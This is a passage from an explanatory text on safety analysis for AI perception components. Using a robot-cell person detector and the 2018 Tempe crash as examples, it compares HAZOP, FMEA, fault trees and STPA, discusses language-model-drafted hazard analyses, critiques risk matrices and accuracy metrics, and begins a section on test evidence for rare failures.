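The simulations also included intermittent errors, which the person detector's table does not list. The detector might detect a technician in one image and miss them in the next, so that the arm stopped and then restarted while they were inside. The team might have found this error with the guide words that CV-HAZOP adds for time. A list of output errors can therefore be incomplete too, but a team is much more likely to complete it than to list every image.

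Causes still matter, because two output errors may share one. If the detector and the light curtain had separate tables, a missed person would look like two unrelated failures unless the team listed the tall pallet as a cause of both. A good analysis therefore needs a fairly complete list of output errors and, for the dangerous ones, as many realistic causes as the team can find.

This approach works best for components with a narrow task. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes listing every possible harm from AI systems as intractable, because harm could occur in too many ways. For the most capable systems, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses guide words as part of a test of how well decision-makers understand a system and its risks. The decision-makers have 90 minutes to find unrecorded weaknesses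 without automated help. The guide words are "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". In the robot cell, "assumed" could lead someone to notice that the safety case assumes nobody will ever crouch behind a trolley.

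## What do failure-mode analysis, fault trees and control-loop analysis add?

A HAZOP starts from what each part is meant to do. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a part that fails, a fault tree starts from the accident, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a command that is unsafe in its context.

We can compare the three methods on one hazard in the robot cell, that the arm moves while a person is inside. In this example, the cell has both the person detector and the light curtain at its entrance.

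### Failure mode and effects analysis

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps of an FMEA:

1. List what each part has to do.
2. List the failure modes, which are the ways each function can go wrong.
3. Trace the effect of each failure mode.
4. Look for its causes.
5. Note the controls that would detect it.
6. Score the failure modes and deal with the highest scores first.

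For the robot cell, the table might include these rows:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sends the same image again and again | The detector reports an empty cell when someone enters | A software error in the camera | Check the time stamp on each image |
| Detector network | Misses people with dark skin more often | The arm doesn't stop for some technicians | Biased training images | Measure the miss rate for each group |
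| Stop relay | Contacts weld together | The arm keeps its power after the stop signal | Too much current | Add a second relay and test both |
| Brake | Takes 0.2 seconds longer to stop the arm | The cell's 0.6-metre margin is gone | A worn lining | Measure the stopping time every day |
| Gripper | Drops parts | Technicians enter more often | A leaking vacuum hose | Count the dropped parts |

The network's row describes a known problem. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard detectors recognise light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones.

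FMEA makes it easy to find the frozen camera because the team has to consider the camera as a separate part. A team that thought only about the network's errors could overlook the problem, since the detector receives a sharp picture of an empty cell and classifies it correctly.

Combinations are harder to find this way. As with separate HAZOP tables, the team can list the curtain and the detector as controls for each other and overlook the tall pallet that defeats both.

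### Fault trees

This mistake is easier to see in a fault tree. The team chooses one unwanted event, called the top event, and works out what could directly cause it. It does the same for each cause until it reaches basic events that it doesn't need to divide further. An OR gate joins causes that can each produce the event alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together to produce it.

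```
The arm keeps moving after someone enters
  OR   the stop signal has no effect
         OR   the relay contacts have welded together
         OR   the brake has worn out
  OR   neither protection sends a stop signal
         AND  the detector sends none
                OR   the network misses the person
                OR   the camera repeats an old image
                OR   a tall pallet hides the person
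         AND  the curtain sends none
                OR   the curtain fails
                OR   a tall pallet mutes the curtain
```

The team can use the tree to find the cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that lead to the top event. A welded relay is a cut set on its own because both protections use the same relay. The pallet is also a cut set on its own because it appears under both protections. A frozen camera leads to the top event only if the curtain also sends no signal.

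The team can also put numbers on the tree. For rare, independent events, it multiplies probabilities at an AND gate and adds them at an OR gate. Suppose someone follows a tall pallet into the cell at one entry in 20,000, as in the earlier example of a common-cause failure. If the team treats the hidden person and the muted curtain as unrelated events, their combination contributes

1/20,000 × 1/20,000 = 1 in 400 million

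If the team recognises that one pallet causes both, the contribution is 1 in 20,000, which is 20,000 times as much. The two trees look almost the same, so the result depends on whether somebody notices that two boxes describe the same pallet.

A fault tree can also leave out something that an FMEA would include. This tree begins when someone enters, so it omits the gripper, even though dropped parts lead to more entries. The FMEA covers this problem in the gripper's row.

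### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA comes from the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. It is meant to cover accidents in which every part works as specified, as well as those in which something breaks. The team takes four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which includes the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. A controller can be software, a person or an organisation.
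3. Go through each command, or control action, and look for contexts in which it is unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might act in this way, and write requirements to prevent it.

At the third step, the team considers whether the controller might withhold the command, give it when doing so is unsafe, give it at the wrong time, or hold it for too long or not long enough.

| | Detector's command to stop | Optimiser's command to resume |
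|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The arm keeps moving when a technician enters | The arm stays still in an empty cell, which is safe |
| Given | The arm stops in an empty cell, which is usually safe | The arm starts while a technician stands inside |
| Mistimed | The signal arrives 0.3 seconds late | The arm starts before the second of two technicians has left |
| Wrong duration | The stop ends while a technician is still inside | The arm stays at full speed after the next technician has entered |

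Suppose the detector's specification requires it to report people who move and to treat anything that has stayed still for 30 seconds as an object. The designers added the 30-second rule because a jacket on a trolley kept stopping the arm. The optimiser's specification requires it to return to full speed as soon as the detector reports that the cell is clear. The optimiser might therefore resume while a technician is standing still inside.

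A technician walks in and the arm stops. The technician stays still for 40 seconds while reading a label on the gripper. After 30 seconds, the detector reports that the cell is clear and the optimiser resumes at full speed.

Both components have met their requirements, but "clear" means "nothing is moving" in one specification and "nobody is inside" in the other. At 1.5 metres per second, the arm covers half a metre in a third of a second, but it takes a second to stop. By the time the detector reacts to the technician's startled movement, it is probably too late. The light curtain doesn't help either, because nobody is crossing it.

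The team can derive a requirement from this scenario that neither specification contains: the arm may resume only when as many people have left as entered. An FMEA team could miss the problem because the detector performs its specified function and so has no failure mode to list. A fault tree can include events that aren't failures, but someone would have to think of adding "the detector reports a clear cell with a person inside".

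STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it wouldn't show the team that the pallet matters far more than two independent failures. The team can also miss a broken part if it stops too early. For example, it would find the welded relay in the fourth step, when it asks why the arm might keep moving. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a published STPA of an emergency braking system that lists the unsafe control actions but omits the later steps.

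### Trials on AI systems and robots

Rismani and colleagues presented FMEA and STPA to 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. In interviews between June and August 2022, participants described the methods as complementary. They liked FMEA's ordered steps but thought it gave little help in analyzing how people and systems interact. STPA covered these interactions better, though participants warned that its control loops could misrepresent social relationships.

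Participants also expected practical difficulties. Some found it hard to divide a model into functions because its features are spread across the whole network. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which the second step of STPA requires. These were first impressions from people who had talked through the steps but not carried out an analysis, and only two of the 30 were engineers.

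In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues then tried both methods on a product that generates images from text. They gathered information from eight developers and evaluators and from workshops with 15 artists. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
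| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't mean that the methods are equally good, since the researchers didn't aim for complete lists. With both methods, they found that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. With STPA, they also found a problem between two teams, as with the two meanings of "clear". The team responsible for ethical questions might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

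The methods also overlapped, since the researchers used FMEA categories such as complete loss, partial loss and excess, which resemble HAZOP's guide words. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the next. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

In their study of the mammography robot, Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD, the version of HAZOP with five guide words, for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA for the actions of radiographers and patients. With STPA, they found that a radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or that a patient might move before the robot had returned to its rest position.

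They revised all 19 original requirements and added eight. They attribute 13 of these 27 changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. For example, SHARD led to a requirement that the robot move to a low-force posture after a fault, and STPA led to a requirement that the system show when its judgement of the patient's posture is provisional.

The researchers limited STPA to human actions, so these counts don't show that SHARD is the better method. They believe either technique alone would probably have missed some hazards. To test this, they would have needed separate teams, each using one technique on the whole system.

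Other studies have compared these methods. Stefanakos and colleagues cite a study of SHARD and STPA for a robot that helps people dress, and *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites a comparison of HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and a fourth method on emergency brakes. Comparing the hazard lists that different methods produce for one system can reveal differences in what analysts look for. To judge which list is more complete, researchers also need a reference list of the system's hazards.

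### Would another team find the same hazards?

A strong test would use a system that has run for years, so that engineers already know its hazards. Several teams would analyse the original design without seeing the accident records, and the researchers would count how many known hazards each team found. Guiochet's comparison of guide words with an earlier workshop was a small step in this direction.

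Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard assessments from car industry projects. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each assessment and agreed on about 90% of them, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

Two teams writing assessments from scratch would probably agree less than the engineers in this study, who had trained on the same rules and were reviewing existing assessments. Every case also concerned the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force unexpectedly, so the engineers didn't have to work out what could go wrong.

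Agreement is difficult to measure because two teams can describe the same hazard in different words. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared STPAs from different language models. Their first program reported total disagreement because the models had named the same controllers differently. They then tried matching entries by shared words and by similarity of meaning. For most kinds of entry, matching by meaning gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher. A claim that two teams "found the same hazards" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how the hazards were matched.

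### Drafts by language models

These methods take a lot of time, which is one reason to let a language model write the first draft. Qi and colleagues also hoped that models could help analysts catch risks that the literature describes but they overlook. Analysts would still have to identify risks that are new or specific to one system.

Researchers had ChatGPT analyse emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand, and compared the results with published STPAs by experts. ChatGPT's work was inadequate without human help. They concluded that repeated exchanges between experts and ChatGPT might produce better results than experts working alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more relevant but tended to make them less comprehensive. In hazard analysis, that loss outweighs the gain, because a team can delete irrelevant entries but may never notice that one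 is missing.

Later work is also encouraging about models as assistants. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on tasks from STPAs that engineers and researchers had built. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT suggested failure modes for products such as electric scooters and car seats, and identified some that human analysts had missed. Such results support using a model to extend a team's list of hazards, but they don't show how many hazards both the team and the model missed.

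A draft can also resemble expert work and still be unreliable. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared general systems engineering documents, not hazard analyses, from three language models with an expert benchmark. Even the set of documents statistically most similar to the experts' text defined requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much. In a fault tree, an invented failure rate could make a dangerous design appear to meet its target.

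Wu and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 of their car industry cases. The models had to describe how each malfunction could lead to harm, name the people at risk and grade the hazard under ISO 26262. They usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the malfunction could lead to harm was only 0.2. Another language model assigned these scores by comparing the answers with the experts' text, and its scores agreed closely with engineers' ratings in a sample of 180 outputs.

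Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but the low score suggests the descriptions lacked much of what the experts considered important. In one example, the experts described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The language model wrote about a "straight urban road" and left out the distance. Both the slope and the distance could affect whether the driver can avoid a collision.

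The models were also weak at grading. The table compares the best result for each grade with a few simple rules that Wu and colleagues wrote, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The scores are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed and wrong classifications and weights rare and common classes equally. A perfect score is 1.

| Grade | Best language model | Simple rules |
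|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

Wu and colleagues tested each model with two kinds of prompt, making 18 combinations. The simple rules did better than 13 of them on controllability.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering generally made their grading worse. Among cases that the experts had given an ASIL, the share that the models graded as needing none rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. In ASIL C cases, the most serious in the data, that share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. These errors are especially dangerous because developers could leave out safety measures that the hazard requires. The written reasoning might also make a reviewer more likely to accept the wrong grade.

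Newer models may do better, and other malfunctions might be easier to grade. But on this evidence, a team should use a language model to suggest hazards and have its own experts assign the grades.

Software around the language model can prevent some mistakes. Tetteh and colleagues list typical faults of tools that use these models, including citing standards that don't exist, writing constraints too vague to test, and keeping no record of which prompt produced which result. Their own tool keeps the model from skipping cases by creating an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

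However, the language model also drafts the control structure that the slots come from. If it left out a technician who can override the detector with a key, the tool would create no slots for the technician's actions, and the finished table would still look complete. Tetteh and colleagues found that written principles improved the tool's safety scores on adversarial prompts, but this doesn't show that the tool finds the hazards that experts would.

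Expert review has a similar limit. Experts drew three of the 126 fault trees in *JFTA-Bench* (2026) by hand and reviewed the rest, which language models had drafted. A missing branch is harder for a reviewer to notice than an AND gate that should be an OR gate. In the robot cell, a reviewer could approve every gate in a tree that omits the pallet. It would be safer for the team to draw its own tree first and then search the model's version for additional branches.

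### Does STPA make the older methods obsolete?

Tetteh and colleagues report that advocates of STPA argue most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that work as designed, whereas FMEA and fault trees deal with broken components. Stefanakos and colleagues add that STPA is often considered able to reveal all the causes that the older methods reveal, and more.

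The example of the technician who stands still supports the advocates. A more accurate detector would not prevent the accident, because the detector already meets its specification. The disengagement figures for self-driving cars also suggest that broken parts are a minor problem. But they don't show that interactions are the main cause, because a functional insufficiency can lie within a single component.

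The claim that the older methods can't handle such systems is too strong. If the team wrote the detector's function as "report everyone inside", an FMEA could include the failure mode "does not report a person who stands still". Rismani and colleagues also applied FMEA to data preparation steps, which had no hardware that could fail. As with HAZOP, the danger is that a team copies a bad specification into its analysis.

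The superset claim is more defensible in principle, because a team can consider any cause at the fourth step of STPA, including a welded relay. Whether it holds in practice depends on the team going that far. The designers would still need another method to show that the stop function meets the rate for PL d. STPA also needs adapting for AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to three AI systems, including a linear regression and an image generator, and produced a guideline for doing so.

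The 737 MAX accidents show how the approaches can reach the same finding from different starting points. An FMEA could start with the faulty sensor, and an STPA with a command that pushed the nose down when it wasn't too high. With either method, a team would have had to trace the effects of the wrong reading into the cockpit to find the extra burden on the pilots.

The trials therefore support combining the methods, though the argument rests more on the methods' logic than on measured results. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA before FMEA because interactions are often harder to change than individual parts. The robot cell's designers could agree on what "clear" means before anyone trains the detector. They could do an FMEA once they had chosen the cameras and relays, and draw fault trees for the hazards that the detector and the curtain must prevent together.

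## Which deviations matter?

Most of the deviations on a team's list can't hurt anyone. To find the ones that can, the team works out, for each deviation, what every later part of the system would do with the wrong output. The team stops when it finds that someone could get hurt, or that a protection that doesn't share the deviation's cause would stop it.

### How late is too late?

At the robot cell's closing speed of 3 metres per second, its 0.6-metre margin means that the detector's report can be late by up to

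0.6 metres ÷ 3 metres per second = 0.2 seconds

If the detector's report comes 0.1 seconds late, the arm still stops in time. If it comes 0.3 seconds late, as in the earlier examples, the arm reaches the technician. Both delays are deviations, but only the second can injure someone.

All the parts from the cameras to the brakes share this tolerance of 0.2 seconds. Suppose the detector is 0.1 seconds late and also places the technician 0.15 metres too far out. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the position error delays the stop by another 0.1 seconds. Each error is harmless alone, but together they use up the tolerance, and a slightly worn brake would then be enough to cause an injury. Designers can prevent this by dividing the 0.2 seconds among the parts in advance and keeping some in reserve.

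A single false alarm is usually safe, but if the arm stops for no reason ten times a shift, staff may switch the detector off. The limit for a detector working alone is about one missed person in 114 years. If one person a year walks in while the detector is off and the arm is moving, the rate is already about 114 times that limit. A detector that misses slightly more people but causes far fewer false alarms could therefore be safer in practice.

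### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels it gave her and the paths it predicted:

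| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Standing still and left lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
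| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The wrong labels need not have been fatal, since the car had to avoid her whatever she was. They became dangerous because the software discarded her earlier positions whenever her label changed. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of such an object, such as following its lane. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane.

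The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled more than 18 metres. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the hardest braking that the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The software was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

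The crash had other causes besides the label changes. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, and Volvo's emergency braking was inactive while Uber's software drove the car.

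After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 in Tempe.

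A team that studied only the detection software might have rated a changing label as a minor deviation, because the software reported some object almost continuously. The danger appeared only in the next step, where each new label erased the evidence that she was crossing the road.

### Ranking deviations by score

Following every deviation this far takes time, so teams often rank them first. In a traditional FMEA, the team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the existing controls are unlikely to find the problem. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deals with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

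Suppose the team scores two failure modes in the robot cell:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stop relay welds together | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| The sorting camera rejects good parts | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

Both failures have the same product of scores, although one can maim a technician and the other wastes shelf parts. The scores are only rankings, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 9 isn't three times as bad as a severity of 3, and a failure with an occurrence score of 6 may be hundreds of times as frequent as one with a score of 2. Ties are also common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products.

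A risk matrix avoids the multiplication. It is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can give the same rating to very different risks and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

To illustrate the second flaw, suppose a matrix classifies a yearly probability above 50% or a loss above €50,000 as high. It rates a deviation as medium if one of the two is high, and as low if neither is.

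| Deviation | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | €35,000 | Low | €14,000 |
| B | 60% | €15,000 | Medium | €9,000 |

A team that followed the ratings would deal with B first, although A causes greater losses on average. Cox found that this kind of misranking is especially likely when frequent events are mild and rare events are severe, and that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because random choices would be better. Many safety problems have this pattern. In the robot cell, false alarms are frequent and mild, while failures to detect a person are rare and may be fatal.

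In 2019, two car industry bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, replaced the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with an "action priority". Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but then look up the combination in a table that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. This gives a priority of high, medium or low. If it is high, the team must improve the design or the controls, or explain why the existing controls are enough.

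The new table separates some cases that used to tie. If the detection score in both examples were 7 instead of 3, both products would be 126, but the relay would have high priority and the sorting camera low. With the original scores, both have low priority. The relay's low rating is justified only if the team is right that welding is rare and that its tests would find it. For a trained component, the occurrence score is often the least certain of the three, so a team would be unwise to drop a severe deviation because its occurrence score is low.

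### From the vehicle's behaviour to the model's errors

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, connects errors in AI components to hazards in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and covers how an AI component could contribute to dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle through hardware faults, mistakes in development or insufficient outputs.

Developers derive the requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements. They then look for output errors that could breach these requirements, trace the errors to causes in the data or the model, and choose countermeasures. A wrong label matters if it can make the vehicle behave dangerously, however rarely it occurs in the test data.

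In the Tempe case, a requirement such as "predict the path of every moving object near the road" would have covered the pedestrian, whatever label the software assigned. A requirement to classify at least 99% of objects correctly would not have revealed the problem, because software could meet it and still discard an object's path each time the label changed.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose the cameras in the robot cell take 12 images a second, or 43,200 an hour. With two one-minute visits an hour, the cell is empty in 96.7% of the images, so a detector that always reported an empty cell would be 96.7% accurate.

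Even a very high accuracy can hide a dangerous detector. Suppose the layout assumes that the detector reacts to the first image of a person. If it misses the first two images, the stop comes a sixth of a second late, which is tolerable. If it misses three, the stop comes a quarter of a second late, and the arm reaches the technician. Now compare two detectors:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
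| Errors | Misses the first three images of every visit | Misses 0.7% of the images of people, at random |
| Accuracy over all images | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| Entries at which the stop comes too late | All | About 3 in 10 million |

Detector 1 is slightly more accurate but useless. Detector 2 very rarely misses three images in a row and stays below the limit of 5 misses in 10 million entries.

Real detectors are unlikely to behave like detector 2, because successive images of the same technician look almost alike. If the network misses a crouching person once, it will probably miss them again a twelfth of a second later. A useful measure therefore has to account for how long a miss lasts and when it happens, as well as how many images it affects.

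### Weighting errors by their consequences

*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) mentions three ways researchers have separated critical errors in pedestrian detection from less critical ones. The first treats a missed pedestrian as less critical if another pedestrian stands in front of them, and the second treats a false alarm as less critical if the supposed pedestrian is far away. The third estimates the time to a possible collision and uses it in training, so that the network learns more from urgent cases.

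Time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. If a technician enters the cell 3.6 metres from the arm, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. If the arm needs one second to stop, 0.2 seconds remain, which is the tolerance calculated earlier. If the technician enters 6 metres from the arm at the same closing speed, one second remains, so a short delay should carry much less weight.

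Time to collision assumes that everyone keeps moving as before. It is undefined for a technician standing still beside a stopped robot arm, even though the technician would be in great danger if the arm restarted. The measure also depends on a correct path. In Tempe, a time to collision based on the software's predictions would have given no warning while the predicted path lay outside the car's lane. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using the true paths from recorded data, but a car on the road has only its predictions.

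For their own design, Kees and colleagues use the simpler rule that missing a pedestrian is worse than detecting one who isn't there. They reason that a miss causes more severe harm, because a pedestrian has no protection in a collision, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end crash in which the car body protects the occupants. A miss is also harder to catch, because another sensor can check a reported pedestrian, but nothing prompts a check when the detector misses someone.

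They therefore make the detector more cautious in poor images. An object detector attaches a confidence score to each object it finds, and the software ignores objects below a threshold. Kees and colleagues measure 12 properties of each image, such as brightness and sharpness, and estimate how closely the image resembles the training images in these respects. If this value is L, the threshold is

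½ + ½ × tanh(α(L − τ))

where τ is roughly the median value for the training images and α sets how abruptly the threshold changes. It is 0.5 for an image of middling quality, and falls towards 0 as the quality gets worse. In a dark image, even a faint hint of a person can therefore count as a detection.

In a test on five images, the quality estimate responded to all six kinds of simulated damage, including darkness, blur and dirt on the lens. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the detector was usually right about the people it reported in poor images, which suggests that the threshold could be lower there. In the robot cell, the method would produce its extra false alarms mainly on the dim night shift. The designers would have to check that these alarms didn't lead the night staff to switch the detector off.

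The rule that a miss is worse than a false alarm also has exceptions. In the simulated street crossing by Nascimento and colleagues, detecting vehicles that weren't there made collisions more likely. Kees and colleagues accept that misses are negligible for safety in cars whose driver must be ready to brake. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt this, because the car's design relied on an operator who wasn't watching the road.

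### The same errors with different controllers

How much an error matters also depends on the program that receives it. Engineers can study this with a perception error model, which adds typical errors to the true positions, much as Nascimento and colleagues did. Yan, Zhang and colleagues used such a model to study a car that follows another at a set distance in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025).

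The model switches at random between normal perception, with small measurement errors, and a failed state in which the distance reading is pure noise. Each failure lasts a quarter of a second on average. In the milder setting, perception fails about once every two seconds of normal operation, so it is in the failed state 11% of the time. In the harsher setting, meant to represent bad weather or poor light, it is in the failed state 43% of the time.

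The researchers compared four controllers. In the milder setting, all four kept the following distance under control when the car in front drove at a constant speed, some more smoothly than others. In the harsher setting, with a car in front that kept changing speed, three lost control of the distance, and collisions occurred within seconds. Only the controller the researchers had designed for perception errors remained stable. When perception fails, it ignores the distance reading and uses only the relative speed.

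The errors were equally frequent for all four controllers, so the detector's error rate could not have predicted which cars would crash. However, the successful controller needs a signal that perception has failed, and there may be no signal when the detector misses an object. Yan and colleagues assumed the error rates instead of measuring them on a real detector, and they acknowledge that such rates can change with weather, traffic and light.

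*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the idea of a tolerance limit to correct a car's perception while it is driving. It builds on "perception contracts", which specify how far the perception output may differ from the truth in each situation without making the system unsafe. For example, a car could misjudge a gap of 60 metres by several metres without danger, but not a gap of 8 metres.

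A car on the road can't compare its output with the truth. The researchers therefore trained a second network to work backwards from an output to the range of situations that could have produced it. The controller acts on the most dangerous situation in that range. If the camera software estimates a gap of 30 metres but the real gap could be anywhere from 20 to 35, the car responds as if the gap were 20.

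Miao and colleagues tested this correction in simulation on 45 cases of lane keeping and car following in which perception errors had made the original system unsafe. It kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%), and the corrected journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 cases to ranges that did not always contain the true situation. This kind of correction therefore depends on a good estimate of how wrong the perception can be.

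### Perception errors or bad decisions?

A car can also detect a danger in time but respond badly. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model both kinds of failure together. They define a hazard as a situation in which the car has to brake, and divide driving into eight states, according to whether the car is fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking or not. They took the rates at which the car moves between these states from recordings of human drivers. They count accidents at more than 15 metres per second as serious.

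The researchers first assumed that the car initially overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 but always responds correctly to a hazard it detects in time. Over 9,100 hours of driving, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.001. They then assumed that perception was perfect but that the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵. The probability of a serious accident rose to 0.012, and that of a minor one to just over 0.02. When they combined both kinds of failure, the driving policy's failure rate still determined almost the whole result.

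Perception errors can still matter. The 1 in 1,000 is a probability per hazard, while the 10⁻⁵ is a rate over time, so the two can't be compared directly. The first calculation is also based on the assumptions that the car always detects an overlooked hazard after a short delay and that no accident can happen before it does. At the model's rates, a car driving fast between intersections has to start braking more than 100 times an hour. In 9,100 hours, it would probably overlook hundreds of hazards, nearly all of which are assumed to be harmless. If some misses lasted until a collision, as in Tempe, the result could be very different.

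Comparing places is more useful because the kind of failure stays the same. At high speed, overlooked hazards led to more accidents between intersections than at them, while at low speed they led to more accidents at intersections. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections. The robot cell's designers could likewise compare a miss at the entrance with a miss beside the gripper.

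### Working back from failed runs

Engineers can also start with the failures and find out which errors caused them. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *STOPWATCH* for software that must find an object, such as a vase, in a simulated home and stop beside it. A conventional system came within 0.25 metres of the object in 76% of runs but succeeded in only 52%, because it often went past the object or stopped in the wrong place.

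The researchers then gave the same software the correct list of visible objects and the correct distance to the target before each step. Its success rate rose from 52% to 89%. The software could evidently search well but often didn't recognise that it had arrived.

They then built a system with a separate perception model. Three perception errors accounted for 69% of its remaining failures. In 43% of the failed runs, the model reported a target that wasn't in view or missed one that was. In 26%, it underestimated the distance to a visible target.

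Liu and colleagues also tried other perception models with the same navigation software. The table shows how often each model reported a visible target and its F1 score for all objects, which reflects both missed objects and reported objects that weren't there. In every case, the software received the correct distance to the target.

| Perception model | Visible targets reported | F1 for all objects | Successful runs |
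|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.2% | 48.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 57.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 58.6% | 81.4% |
| Model by Liu and colleagues | 77.9% | 71.3% | 78.6% |

GPT-6 Astra had a much lower F1 score than the researchers' own model but led to more successful runs, because it rarely missed the target and its errors about other objects mattered less. Counting only missed targets would also have been misleading, because GPT-6 Luna missed fewer than the researchers' model but led to fewer successful runs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to targets that Luna reported by mistake.

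A failure in this study is an unsuccessful search, not an injury, and the simulated homes don't change while the software is working. Even the fastest version of GPT-6 Astra took 9.3 seconds per step, compared with one second for the researchers' model. A 9.3-second delay would be far too slow for the person detector, which can be at most 0.2 seconds late.

The method itself would suit the robot cell. The designers could replay recorded entries in a simulation and correct one kind of error at a time, first the delays, then the positions, then the missed people. If correcting the positions prevented most of the simulated injuries, a better camera mounting might improve safety more than a more accurate network would.

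## How much evidence shows that a deviation is rare enough?

Missing a person is one of the deviations that matter in the robot cell, so the designers need evidence of how often the detector does it. The cell's risk grade allows it to miss at most 5 people in 10 million entries if it works alone, or 1 in 200 if an independent light curtain backs it up. Testing whether the detector meets the first limit would take centuries, but testing the second would take less than two weeks.

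### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the detector misses each person with the same probability p, whatever happened at other entries. Its chance of getting through n entries without a miss is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The designers choose n so that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

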